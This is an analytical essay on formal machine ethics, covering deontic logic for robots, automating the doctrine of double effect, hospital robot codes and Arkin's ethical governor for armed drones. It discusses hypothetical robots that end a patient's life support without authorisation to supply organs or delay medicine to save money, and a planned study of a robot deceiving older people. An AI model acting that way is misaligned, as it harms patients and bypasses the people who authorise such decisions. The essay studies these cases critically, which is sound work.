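The two target conditions describe a robot that never does wrong, but the people around it will do wrong. Bringsjord and his co-authors named this as the first of three problems for their method and illustrated it with a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Let *s* be "Jones performs life-saving surgery" and *t* be "Jones tells the patient that he will perform it".

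1. O(*s*). Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. O(*s* → *t*). It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient.
3. ¬*s* → O(¬*t*). If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬*s*. He does not perform it.
5. O(*s*) → O(*t*), from line 2 by A2.
6. O(*t*), from lines 1 and 5 by modus ponens.
7. O(¬*t*), from lines 3 and 4 by modus ponens.
8. ¬O(¬*t*), from line 6 by A3, which contradicts line 7.

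The first four lines describe a situation that could happen in any hospital, but they are inconsistent in SDL. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum called this the most severe of deontic logic's paradoxes.

The paradox could lead an armed robot to kill civilians. Suppose that a soldier ought to clear a building of civilians, and that it ought to be that if he clears it, the robot demolishes it. If he doesn't clear it, the robot ought not to demolish it. Suppose also that he doesn't clear it. If *s* now means that the soldier clears the building and *t* that the robot demolishes it, the same derivation leads to line 8, which now means that demolition is permissible. A robot that acted on the first proof of permissibility it found would demolish the building with the civilians inside.

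One remedy is to tie each obligation to a situation. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) used an operator for what an agent ought to do at a given time in a given situation, which they said blocks the standard contradictions. The duty to demolish then applies only when the soldier has cleared the building, and the duty to hold back only when he has not. The robot can no longer combine the two duties, but it must know which situation it is in.

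### How long a proof takes

Murakami showed that Horty's logic, as he axiomatised it, is decidable, so a program can always determine in a finite time whether a formula is provable. But a rule such as "do not attack hospitals" applies to every object *x*, and such rules need first-order logic, which is undecidable. A thorough search will eventually find any proof that exists, but it may never end if there is none. A robot that has found no proof after ten seconds therefore cannot always tell whether one exists.

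The overseers can set a time limit for the prover and treat no answer as "no verdict". If the prover runs out of time, the robot stays idle instead of risking a wrong action. This is a good default for an attack drone but a poor one for a robot that is obliged to give a patient oxygen, because the patient still needs it after the time limit has passed.

In his slides, Bringsjord made the much stronger claim that ethical reasoning is beyond what Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do. If he is right, faster hardware will never remove the need for human help. The method does not depend on that claim, because a prover can be useful without settling every ethical question.

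The 2006 paper's claims about speed were optimistic. The paper estimated that the code, the general truths and the local facts would presumably total no more than four million formulas, and cited a 2004 project as evidence that programs could already reason over that many fast enough. Provers have improved a great deal since then, but the number of formulas is a poor guide to difficulty, because even a small set can have consequences that take a very long search to find. The estimate also fits a hospital, whose floor plan rarely changes, better than a battlefield, where the robot would have to revise its facts and repeat its proofs every few seconds.

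### Proof and testing

The argument for requiring proof rests on trust. Engineers can test software on many cases and infer from its successes that it will keep succeeding, or they can prove that it will behave as expected. The first approach, "enumerative induction", "will get us killed", according to the slides, because a robot can pass every trial and still fail the next real case, as the 2006 paper points out.

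If a robot's decision depends on 30 yes-or-no conditions, there are more than a billion combinations, and testers will try only a tiny fraction of them. A proof about the decision rule can cover all of them at once.

The prover shows only that an action is permissible if the formulas in Γ are true, and many of those formulas come from sensors. If an image classifier wrongly reports that a building is not a hospital once in every thousand buildings, it will give the prover about ten false premises across 10,000 buildings. The prover's deductions from those premises will still be valid. Engineers can learn the classifier's error rate only by testing, so the reliability of the whole robot still depends on the kind of inference that Bringsjord warned against.

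The proof also doesn't cover what happens between the decision and its effects. Even a perfect proof that the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was a lawful target would not have kept the drone from hitting the apartment building. And Γ may lack a fact that matters. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, argued that following the law of war is far more demanding than it seems, in part because it requires "global reasoning". For example, a ceasefire signed in another country can make an attack unlawful without changing anything in the drone's camera view.

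Proof is still useful because it can rule out one source of error, faulty reasoning from the ethical code, and because it leaves a list of premises that investigators can check after a death. Overseers should require both proof and tests of the sensors and the weapon.

### Automating the doctrine of double effect

The most ambitious later work tries to formalise the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from harm that is merely foreseen. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote the doctrine in the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic that represents events and their effects over time and has operators for what agents know, believe, desire, intend and ought to do.

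Let μ(*f*, *y*) be the value of a state of affairs *f* at time *y*, and let *H* be a time horizon. An action that an agent performs at time *t* complies with the doctrine if it meets these conditions:

- F1: the action is not forbidden.
- F2: its net value exceeds a positive threshold γ. Summing over every moment *y* from *t* + 1 to *H*, Σ [Σ μ(*f*, *y*) for states the action starts − Σ μ(*f*, *y*) for states it ends] > γ.
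- F3a: the agent intends at least one good effect, and F2 still holds without the other good effects.
- F3b: Γ does not prove that the agent intends any bad effect.
- F4: Γ proves that no bad effect is a means to a good one.

A fifth condition, stated only in words, is that the agent would rather not be in the situation and that the action is unavoidable. The formal version omits this condition because it requires difficult reasoning about how things might have been.

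To apply F4, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test whether a harm is a means to the good effect. They delete every formula that mentions the people or objects involved in the harm, and check whether the good effect still follows. If it doesn't, the harm was a means. Suppose a strike on an arms factory kills people in the house next door. The factory is still destroyed if the neighbours are deleted, so their deaths are a side effect. If the purpose of a strike is to terrify a town by killing its residents, deleting the residents also removes the terror, so their deaths are a means.

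They tested the conditions on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing someone in front of it. They assigned each death a value of −1 and set γ at 0.5. The program found that switching met all four conditions and that pushing failed F4, because without the person on the track nothing stops the trolley. The doctrine's defenders usually reach the same verdicts. The theories contained 39 and 38 formulas. Simulating each action took about a second, and the remaining checks for both scenarios took about another second in total.

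The demonstration showed that a computer can apply the doctrine to a situation that people have already described. The programmers supplied the tracks, the value of a death and the duty to save the two people, and the agent's intention followed from that duty. Nothing was uncertain, and the two researchers acknowledged that their system could not handle uncertainty. The gap between 39 formulas and a possible four million also makes it unclear how the method would perform in a real hospital or battle.

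The conditions themselves are too permissive for a weapon. F2 compares benefit and harm by subtraction, so with γ at 0.5 a robot could kill 100 bystanders as a side effect of saving 101 people. The formal version doesn't require the action to be unavoidable, so the robot could do this even if it had another way to save everyone. The philosopher Michael Walzer wanted soldiers to make a positive effort to reduce harm to civilians, but none of the four formal conditions requires that.

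F3b is weak in another way, because it requires only that the prover fail to show a bad intention. A robot whose theory contains nothing about its intentions would meet this condition, and so might one whose prover ran out of time.

### Finding out what a machine intends

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord responded to part of this problem by requiring access to a system's intentions at all times. They imagined two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. The cars behave identically, but only the one without this intention complies with the doctrine. The researchers concluded that nobody could verify a complete black box, and that asking it to report its intentions would mean relying on its honesty. A planning program with an explicit goal is much easier to check.

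Recent attempts to measure intention in learned systems also have trouble separating intended harm from foreseen harm. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines an "intention quotient" that measures where an agent's chance of reaching a state falls between the lowest and highest chances its available actions allow. If a robot could make a bystander's death anywhere from 10% to 90% likely, and its behavior makes it 80% likely, the quotient is (80 − 10) / (90 − 10), or about 0.88. On its own, this number does not show whether the harm was intended or only foreseen. Switching the trolley raises the chance of the bystander's death from 0 to 1, so the quotient for that death is 1, the maximum, even though the death is a side effect.

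*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes another definition, under which agents intend the effects without which they would consider their action a failure. By this definition, the person who switches the trolley does not intend to kill, but the person who pushes may not either, because pushing succeeds if the victim's body stops the trolley, even if he survives. The 2017 test avoids that result by deleting the victim himself, not just his death. Programmers must therefore choose between accounts of intention that philosophers have not reconciled, and the choice can determine whether the robot may kill.

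What a robot can prove permissible also depends on its logic of intention. The logic for Kant's ethics in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) includes a rule that anyone who wills something also wills everything it entails. If the robot's theory states that switching the trolley entails the bystander's death, a robot that wills the switch also wills the death, so the doctrine of double effect can no longer permit the switch. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) offers a logic designed to avoid this, in which agents need not intend all the side effects they foresee.

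### Later systems

In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) of the Rensselaer group applied double effect to guns by simulating an AI that guards weapons. It proved in under a second that it must lock an attacker's rifle, and in three seconds that it must not lock a police weapon whose use would kill the attacker and save four officers. The researchers called their simulations simple. The AI would also have to determine what the people holding the guns intended, which is harder than reading a planning program's goal.

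RAIR Lab kept working on the gaps in its method. Its *Publication List* includes work on self-sacrifice, ethical reasoning under uncertainty and virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. In 2006 the researchers wanted every proof to come with an explanation in ordinary English. The list's paper on such explanations dates from 2022 and has "Toward" in its title, so the requirement was evidently still hard to meet.

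Olson objects to the wider approach because hand-written rules leave out the purposes of actions and depend on people being able to list their moral intuitions in advance. A ban on harm, for instance, would stop a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient. His logic instead tests a maxim, which is an action together with its purpose. It permits the action only if the action would still achieve that purpose when everyone with the same purpose acted the same way. A false promise to repay a loan fails because no lender would believe it if everyone seeking a loan made one. People have to write fewer moral rules under this approach, but the logic needs a lot of factual knowledge about how others would respond. Overseers also have less control, because the verdicts come from Kant's test rather than from a list they approved.

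Other researchers verify a machine before anyone uses it, which comes closer to the original demand for assurance in advance. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes how Ghosh and Smith classify actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden in a simplified model of a system, then use model checking, an automated search through the model's possible states, to analyse the system's ethical behaviour. Dennis and colleagues verified that an agent picks the most ethical plan available under a given policy. That goal differs from the one set in 2006, because the Rensselaer robot suspends itself if every plan breaks the code, while an agent that ranks plans carries out the least bad one. Ranking may suit a ventilator, which must do something, better than a weapon, which can usually hold its fire.

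Some of the newest work does not involve robots. Priya and Rao tested their logic, which adds time to obligation and permission, on a loan-prediction system and on COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Other researchers are trying to combine obligations with learning. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives a learning agent an ethics module based on Horty's account of reasons, with components meant to guarantee that the agent complies with the obligations the module infers.

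## Hospital robots with power over life

Bringsjord and colleagues tried their proof method on an imaginary intensive care unit in 2020, which was then in the future. Two robots work there overnight. R1 looks after H1, a trauma patient on life support whose carers expect to wean her off it as her strength returns. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain that takes a very costly medicine to control.

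The robot R1 could end patient H1's life support (*term*) without human authorisation so that her organs go to five people who will soon die without transplants. R1 has information about the five because software agents in the same hospital manage the waiting lists. The robot R2 could delay patient H2's medicine (*delay*) to save the hospital money.

### Four codes and four outcomes

The formulas use Horty's operators Ought ("ought to see to it that") and Sees ("sees to it that"), with ∧ for "and". The overseers have four candidate codes. One is called O, which is not the operator O of standard deontic logic.

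- J → Ought(R1, *term*). This harsh utilitarian code obliges R1 to end H1's life support and says nothing about R2.
- O → Ought(R2, ¬*delay*). This code, closer to common sense, obliges R2 to give the medicine on time and says nothing about R1.
- J* → J ∧ Ought(R2, *delay*). This code extends J to R2.
- O* → O ∧ Ought(R1, ¬*term*). This code extends O to R1.

The English version of J* in the 2006 paper assigns R1 the duty to delay, but the formula assigns it to R2, as the example requires. A real code would classify everything the robots could do, but Bringsjord and colleagues used only two actions for simplicity.

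They then ranked the four possible outcomes, from best to worst:

| R1 | R2 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sustains life support | Gives the medicine | +!! |
| Sustains life support | Delays the medicine | − |
| Ends life support | Gives the medicine | −! |
| Ends life support | Delays the medicine | −!! |

They chose labels instead of numbers so that the example would not seem to assume utilitarianism.

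For each of the four codes *C*, the overseers use the prover to check whether *C* ⊢ (+!!), that is, whether the best outcome follows if *C* is in force. It follows only under O*.

The three negative answers have different causes. If the robots obey J*, the worst outcome follows. If they obey J, H1 dies whatever R2 does. Code O allows the best outcome but does not guarantee it, because R1 could kill H1 without breaking the code. The overseers therefore can't tell from a "no" alone whether a code is wicked or only incomplete.

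### From O* to the best outcome

The proof for O* is short:

1. O*, by supposition.
2. O* → O ∧ Ought(R1, ¬*term*), from the definition of the code.
3. O, from lines 1 and 2.
4. Ought(R1, ¬*term*), from lines 1 and 2.
5. O → Ought(R2, ¬*delay*), from the definition of O.
6. Ought(R2, ¬*delay*), from lines 3 and 5.
7. Sees(R1, ¬*term*), from line 4, assuming that R1 meets its obligation.
8. Sees(R2, ¬*delay*), from line 6, assuming that R2 meets its obligation.
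9. Sees(R1, ¬*term*) ∧ Sees(R2, ¬*delay*) → (+!!), from the ranking.
10. (+!!), from lines 7, 8 and 9.

Up to line 6 the proof concerns what the robots ought to do, and from line 7 it concerns what they actually do. Only the assumption of obedience connects the two. The three researchers state it as a rule about "stringent" obligations, where *R* is either robot:

Ought(*R*, Ought(*R*, *P*)) → Sees(*R*, *P*).

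In words, if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that *P*, then it sees to it that *P*. But the codes contain only single obligations, so lines 7 and 8 don't follow from the rule as written. The overseers could fix this by adding that every obligation in the code is stringent, or by applying the rule to single obligations.

The researchers also compare the rule to the theorem that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, which comes from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. The comparison doesn't help much, because no theorem of that kind can show that a physical machine does what it ought to do.

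The proof therefore assumes that the robots obey. The paper concludes that under O* neither robot can "perform a misdeed", but this holds only for robots that already meet their obligations. If a software fault made R1 shut off H1's oxygen, the assumption behind line 7 would be false, but rechecking the proof would reveal no error. Engineers need separate evidence for lines 7 and 8, such as a verified control program and tests of the pumps and valves. A mechanism that physically blocks any action lacking a proof of permissibility would provide part of that evidence.

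The overseers make an ethical choice in line 9. Their ranking leaves out the five people waiting for organs, so it gives their deaths no weight against H1's. Most people would probably agree that R1 must not kill her, but a supporter of J would not. If the overseers attached the label +!! to the outcome in which R1 kills H1 and R2 delays the medicine, the same program would select J*, and its proof would be just as valid. A utilitarian who cared about the five lives and about H2's pain would attach the label to the outcome in which R1 kills H1 and R2 gives the medicine. None of the four codes would then pass, because J leaves R2 free to delay the medicine and J* requires the delay.

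Overseers can use the queries to check whether a code guarantees what they already want, but not to decide which code is right. This check is still useful, because a hospital board that read O on its own might approve it without noticing that it leaves H1 unprotected.

### Learning from ethicists' verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, took a different approach to medical ethics, starting from the prima facie duties of the philosopher W. D. Ross. Each duty binds us unless a weightier one overrides it. Ross gave no general formula for weighing these duties, so the Andersons had a program learn one from cases that ethicists had already judged.

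The MedEthEx system advises health workers when a patient refuses a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. People score how far each option satisfies or violates three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. In the training cases, they also enter the option that ethicists consider right. For example, if a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save their life, ethicists would accept a refusal based on a long-held religious belief but question one based on an irrational fear of medicines.

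The program learned a general principle, roughly that the worker should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause harm or forgo a great benefit. The dilemma has 18 possible cases, and the program needed only four of them to learn a principle that covered the rest, though ethicists could have judged all 18 in an afternoon. Deciding whether a particular patient's refusal is fully autonomous is harder, and the program leaves that to whoever enters the scores.

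The Andersons then applied the method to robots that remind older people to take their medicine. *Robot be good* argues that robots that assist the elderly may face ethical dilemmas even in everyday situations. The reminder system uses the time a dose is due, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how quickly the harm would develop or the good would be lost. It then reminds the patient, waits, or notifies an overseer such as a doctor. The robot can leave a patient alone if she refuses a mild painkiller, but if she refuses a heart drug, the case for calling the doctor grows stronger with each hour. The Andersons demonstrated the system on a small humanoid robot. The demonstration shows that a learned principle can control a machine, but it doesn't show that patients do better with it.

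Learning can also continue after the overseers have approved the robot. Franz Inc., whose programming language the Andersons used, describes the learning process as ongoing on its page *EthEl*, and says the program learns both the principles and how to represent them. A robot that a hospital approved in January might therefore follow a different ethical code by June. The board could freeze the principle after approval, or require ethicists to review every change.

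The method also depends on ethicists agreeing. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that a system built on intuitions has to deal with conflicts between them. They instead derive principles from the requirement that an agent's reasons for acting be coherent, and claim that this gives a better account of when to respect autonomy. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* rejects the list of duties altogether and argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have one duty, to bring about enough expected welfare, though not necessarily the most possible. Such a machine would not have to weigh duties against each other, but a patient's refusal would matter only through its effect on welfare.

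Later systems also use several values but combine them differently. METHAD, a medical ethics advisor, represents the features of a case as nodes in a network of causal links. It starts from the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress, which add justice to the duties in MedEthEx. The medication robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) scores each action for the resident's wellbeing and autonomy, and also considers expert opinions and a "character" that people can adjust. It has two fixed rules: it must not disobey the resident, and it must tell a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the medicine. If the resident also says "don't tell anyone", the robot must break one of these rules.

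### A governor for conversations

Parkinson's disease can weaken control of the facial muscles, so that a patient looks blank while feeling upset or embarrassed. Caregivers may misread the patient, and care can suffer. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin proposed a robot that would sit with a patient and caregiver during a task such as sorting the week's pills and intervene if either person's dignity was at risk.

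They adapted it from Arkin's military ethical governor. In an interview with Weng (2017) for *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin explained that its rules came from guides to occupational therapy instead of the law of war. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the two governors as having the same basic architecture. But the military version only grants or refuses permission to fire, while the medical version has to choose something to say or do.

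The robot takes in sound, video, readings from a pressure sensor in the patient's seat and the patient's medical history. Software turns these into true-or-false statements and compares them with six rules. The patient must not yell, use foul language, interrupt or withdraw into silence, and must stay until the session ends. Both people must be safe. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume over the first few minutes. It then counts the patient as yelling if their voice stays more than a set number of decibels above that average for a set time.

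The robot responds with a spoken sentence and a gesture. It may turn its head to an angry patient and suggest calming down, or tell the patient and caregiver to stop because something is unsafe. If the patient breaks several rules at once, the robot puts safety first and chooses at random between rules of equal rank. It records which responses have failed so that it doesn't repeat them. For milder problems, a companion component estimates the patient's shame and the caregiver's empathy and responds to a gap between them with gestures alone, according to *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim's summary of the project.

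An expert on Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules and warned that the robot should not blame patients. Shim and Arkin revised them, but the problem persisted. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020) reports that the researchers showed nine elderly people four videos of acted scenes and interviewed them. The viewers approved of the robot in the scene where it enforced safety, but in the other three they found it judgemental and commanding, and suggested that it discreetly alert the caregiver instead.

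Nine people watching actors can notice that a robot's manner is offensive, but they can't establish whether the robot would recognise a real quarrel or improve anyone's care. Five of the six rules also apply only to the patient, although they were meant to protect patients from stigma. Parkinson's often makes patients' voices quieter and their faces less expressive, so a robot following the rule against silence might even treat a patient who is speaking as withdrawn.

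### How a hospital differs from a battlefield

A soldier doesn't need an enemy's consent to shoot him, but a nurse normally needs a patient's consent even for an injection that will help. In many countries, a competent adult can refuse treatment that would save her life. A hospital code must therefore include facts that patients themselves create and can change at any moment. Roughly, for a treatment *a*, a patient *h* and a time *t*:

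Unless Consents(*h*, *a*, *t*), Ought(R1, ¬Give(*a*, *h*, *t*)).

The overseers would have to add exceptions for emergencies and for patients who cannot decide. A signed form may be good evidence of consent, but it doesn't prove that the patient understood it or still agrees. Consent also makes deception more serious. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a planned study of a robot that deceives older people during pill-sorting training to reduce their frustration, and acknowledges a trade-off with safety. A person cannot make an informed choice about whether to keep sorting her pills alone if a robot has misled her about how well she does it.

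Hospitals also owe a duty of care to every patient. The law of war can permit an attack that will probably kill civilians, but a surgeon cannot treat H1's death as collateral damage from five transplants. This duty is harder to meet when there isn't enough care for everyone. Hospitals ration expensive medicines, and whether R2's delay would be wrong depends partly on what the money would do for other patients, which the 2006 example leaves out. A real code would need a rationing policy, which the hospital board should write before a shortage so that R2 doesn't have to decide how to ration care.

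For designers, the biggest difference between military and hospital robots is that a hospital robot can do serious harm by failing to act. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes a military design whose governor can replace an unethical attack with no response, which the design counts as permissible. A ventilator that doesn't respond can kill its patient. The three researchers used first-order logic for the battlefield, but thought deontic logic was better suited to deeper reasoning in health care.

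A hospital robot suspended while people deliberate therefore needs a default that keeps the patient safe. R1 could hold the ventilator at the last settings a doctor approved and call a nurse. R2 has no easy default, because many strong painkillers can slow breathing, but stopping them would leave H2 in agony.

The wording of O* shows how easily a code can fail to cover harm caused by inaction. The 2006 paper defines *term* as ending H1's life support without authorisation, but its English version of O* requires that "H1's life is sustained", which is much stronger. If H1's breathing tube comes loose and R1 does nothing, R1 has not performed *term*, yet H1 may die. But R1 could not guarantee to keep her alive whatever happens, since her heart might fail. The overseers probably want something in between, such as a duty to restore her air supply if R1 can and to call for help if it can't.

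### Medical autonomy now, and who may end life support

Hospitals in 2025 and 2026 had nothing like the robots imagined for 2020 in the 2006 paper. Most surgical robots reproduce the movements of a surgeon's hands, and some cut bone according to a plan that a surgeon has approved. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out a long stage of gallbladder removal by itself, but it operated on organs taken from dead pigs.

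The medical machines with the most independent power over life are less conspicuous. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock without anyone's approval. If it fails to recognise the rhythm, the patient may die. Some ventilators adjust their own settings and gradually reduce support as a patient recovers. One established system then tests whether the patient can breathe with little help and notifies staff that they may consider disconnecting her, but the staff make the decision. Part of R1's job, weaning H1 off life support, is thus already automated, but there appears to be no approved machine that decides to end life support and let a patient die.

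The law on who may authorise withdrawing ventilation varies by country. In England, doctors must stop ventilation if a competent patient refuses it. If the patient cannot decide, a valid advance refusal or an attorney with the right powers can settle the matter. Otherwise, doctors decide in the patient's best interests after consulting the family, and a court can resolve serious disputes. In the United States, the patient or a surrogate generally decides under state law, and a clinician gives the order. A robot could check that such an order exists before acting on it, but it would not authorise the death.

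English law also shows why authorisation matters to the meaning of *term*. In the 1993 case of Tony Bland, a young man left in a persistent vegetative state by the Hillsborough stadium disaster, Lord Goff reasoned that a doctor who withdraws life support is omitting further treatment, whereas an intruder who switches off the same machine is actively interfering with the doctor's treatment. A robot carrying out a doctor's lawful order would presumably be in the doctor's position, and R1 acting on its own would be closer to the intruder.

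Hospitals have another protection that the 2006 example lacks. They normally keep the decision to withdraw treatment separate from the transplant team, so that nobody ends one patient's care to obtain organs for another. R1 breaches this separation if it can read the transplant waiting lists. The overseers could restore it by denying R1 access to the lists, which would leave R1 without the information it needs to plan the five transplants.

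## Checking each strike with an ethical governor

An armed drone becomes more dangerous when it has less information about what surrounds its target, unlike R1, which a hospital can make safer by denying it information. An ethical governor therefore collects facts about a proposed strike before checking it against the rules. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe a prototype they ran in a simulator. They named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. They call their governor largely a "bolt-on component" because it checks actions proposed by a separate controller.

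In one of their scenarios, an unmanned aircraft flies a set route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two "kill zones". In the second zone it finds a convoy with a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The researchers had set the controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so only the governor could prevent a strike.

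### Evidence and rules

The governor first turns sensor data, the mission orders and the proposed attack into simple statements, such as "the target is within a kill zone". In the full design, each identification is a pair (*p*, λ), where *p* is a class such as "combatant" and λ is the system's certainty. People set a threshold τ before the mission, and the robot may not attack a target if λ is below τ. If the certainties are accurate, a 95% threshold allows targets with up to a one-in-20 chance of misidentification.

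The statements go to a shared store called a blackboard. The governor rebuilds them every time the controller proposes a response, so a new fact can block a strike that the rules would have allowed a moment earlier.

A component called the constraint marshaller then fetches all the active rules. Each rule is a short record. The one that protects cultural sites reads, in part:

- Type: prohibition.
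- Origin: laws of war.
- Full description: nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science.
- Activity: active.
- Logical form: TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark.

The governor uses the type, the activity field and the logical form to decide whether the robot may fire. The origin and the descriptions let an operator see why the governor blocked a strike.

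The rules come from two databases. Long-term memory holds the law of war, which rarely changes and which nobody can alter without "two-key permission", much as a bank may require two people to open a vault. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for one mission. This split matches the division of authority among overseers, since a commander can replace the mission rules without changing the legal ones. The design also records operator overrides in the activity field, so locking a legal rule's text does not guarantee that the rule stays in force.

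### The decision

The governor considers lethal force only while people have authorised it, there is a military need for it and someone has accepted responsibility. It then asks four questions:

1. Has the system identified the target with enough certainty? If not, the robot may not attack.
2. Does any active prohibition apply? If so, the robot holds its fire. If an identified enemy has surrendered or is wounded, it asks friendly forces to take him prisoner. Otherwise it reports the problem and makes a new plan.
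3. Does at least one active obligation to attack apply? If not, the robot holds its fire and continues its mission.
4. Can the robot attack in a way that keeps civilian harm acceptable for this target? If so, it attacks in the least harmful way its search has found. If not, it continues its mission.

The main algorithm in the 2009 paper had no branch for a "no" answer to the fourth question, although a separate calculation could return a failure. Arkin and colleagues added the branch in their later overview.

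For an identified target and a proposed attack *a*, the last three questions amount to

Fire(*a*) only if no prohibition applies to *a*, at least one obligation applies to *a*, and *a* is proportionate.

Lethal force is therefore never optional for the robot. An ordinary code may leave a soldier free to shoot a retreating enemy or let him go, but the governor forbids any killing that its rules do not require. This is a useful safeguard because the robot will not attack a type of target that the commander forgot to mention.

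The safeguard has a drawback. Rules of engagement often permit soldiers to fire without requiring them to, and programmers have to rewrite these permissions as obligations or the robot will never shoot. The rule for the convoy was "Enemy convoys must be engaged". A human pilot who thought a convoy looked harmless might let it pass, but a robot with this rule would need a separate prohibition to do the same.

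In practice, the obligation also works only as a written permission. The governor checks just the attacks that the controller proposes, so it cannot make the robot attack a convoy that the controller ignores.

Missing information affects obligations and prohibitions differently. If the system fails to establish that the vehicles are an enemy convoy, no obligation applies and the robot does not fire. But if it has no record of a clinic in a nearby basement, the prohibition that should protect the clinic is presumably not triggered. The governor thus requires evidence that the target is hostile, but not that its surroundings are clear.

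The prototype's interpreter, written in the programming language Lisp, uses propositional logic, which can combine whole statements with words such as "and" but cannot express "for every object *x*". Because the list of statements is fixed, the program can quickly work out whether each rule applies, and it avoids the open-ended searches that a theorem prover can get stuck in. In an interview published by Robohub, Arkin said that the logic "doesn't have to be deep" because the rules are so explicit in many cases. But hard questions still have to be settled outside the rules. For example, someone has to program what counts as "within proximity" of a landmark, and the rule does not state that choice.

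### Soldiers at a funeral

In a second scenario, the governor blocks an attack. The aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside the first kill zone, and the controller proposes to attack them. The blackboard records that the system has identified the target and that the target is near a cultural landmark. The prohibition therefore applies, so the interpreter sends a message to the lethality permitter, the last gate before the weapons. The permitter suppresses the attack, the aircraft resumes its route, and the system reports the rule responsible. Arkin and his co-authors later said they had based the scenario loosely on a real event.

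The governor worked as designed, but its verdict depended on how the designers had translated the law. The rule is described as protecting cultural property from attack, but its logical form forbids attacking any enemy near such property. The researchers also had to decide that a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

They translated the protection of hospitals differently. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy, although it is close to a hospital. The governor accounts for the hospital only later, when it rejects places where dropping a bomb would damage the building. The robot could therefore attack soldiers beside a hospital, but not soldiers beside a cemetery.

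### Moving the bomb

Once the convoy strike has passed the first three questions, the collateral damage estimator looks for an acceptable way to carry it out. It uses a table of weapons, for which the researchers made up the numbers:

| Weapon | Effectiveness against a small convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
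| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The estimator starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position from which that weapon would neutralise the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition, such as those that would damage the hospital. For each remaining position, it estimates the casualties and the damage to buildings, which the researchers together call "carnage", and it keeps the position with the least carnage. If that position would still cause too much harm for a target of this importance, the estimator repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the governor suppresses the attack.

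In the simulation, the estimator moves the GBU-12's release position so that the bomb damages neither the hospital nor the apartment building. It finds no position that is certain to spare all civilians, and the strike it approves may kill someone in the taxi.

The estimator stops at the first weapon that passes, so it finds the least harmful position for that weapon but not the least harmful attack overall. The aircraft also carries four Hellfires, which in this table injure civilians only within 20 feet. If the taxi is farther than that from the convoy and each missile has an independent 20% chance of success, firing all four gives a 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% chance of at least one success with no expected harm to the taxi. The bomb has a 90% chance of success. A commander might reasonably prefer either option, but the estimator never compares them.

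The hospital is also less protected than it seems, because the prohibition appears to depend on the 500-foot radius for damage to buildings. A bomb that landed 600 feet away would pass this test, even though the patients would be well inside the 2,000-foot radius for harm to civilians. Their safety would then depend on the casualty estimate and how much harm the overseers accept.

### How much harm is acceptable

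The governor takes the acceptable level of harm from another table. Its rows rank the military necessity of the target from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage the governor may accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin and colleagues call these values purely hypothetical, but the form of the table is part of the design, and an army would have to fill it in without an agreed measure of "excessive" harm. In this version, a target at level 5 justifies "high" damage with no upper limit, although the law of war does not allow unlimited civilian deaths even for a very important target.

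The ratings also have to be consistent, but those in the paper's own example aren't. It first describes the necessity of the mission's targets as "relatively low" and rates it 2. When it explains the convoy strike, it calls the necessity of targets in the same area "moderate", which most readers would take to mean 3. At level 2 the governor may accept only low collateral damage, while at level 3 it may accept medium damage. The paper doesn't say how many deaths count as low or medium. If an army classified one death as medium, the bomb that threatens the taxi would be forbidden at level 2 and permissible at level 3.

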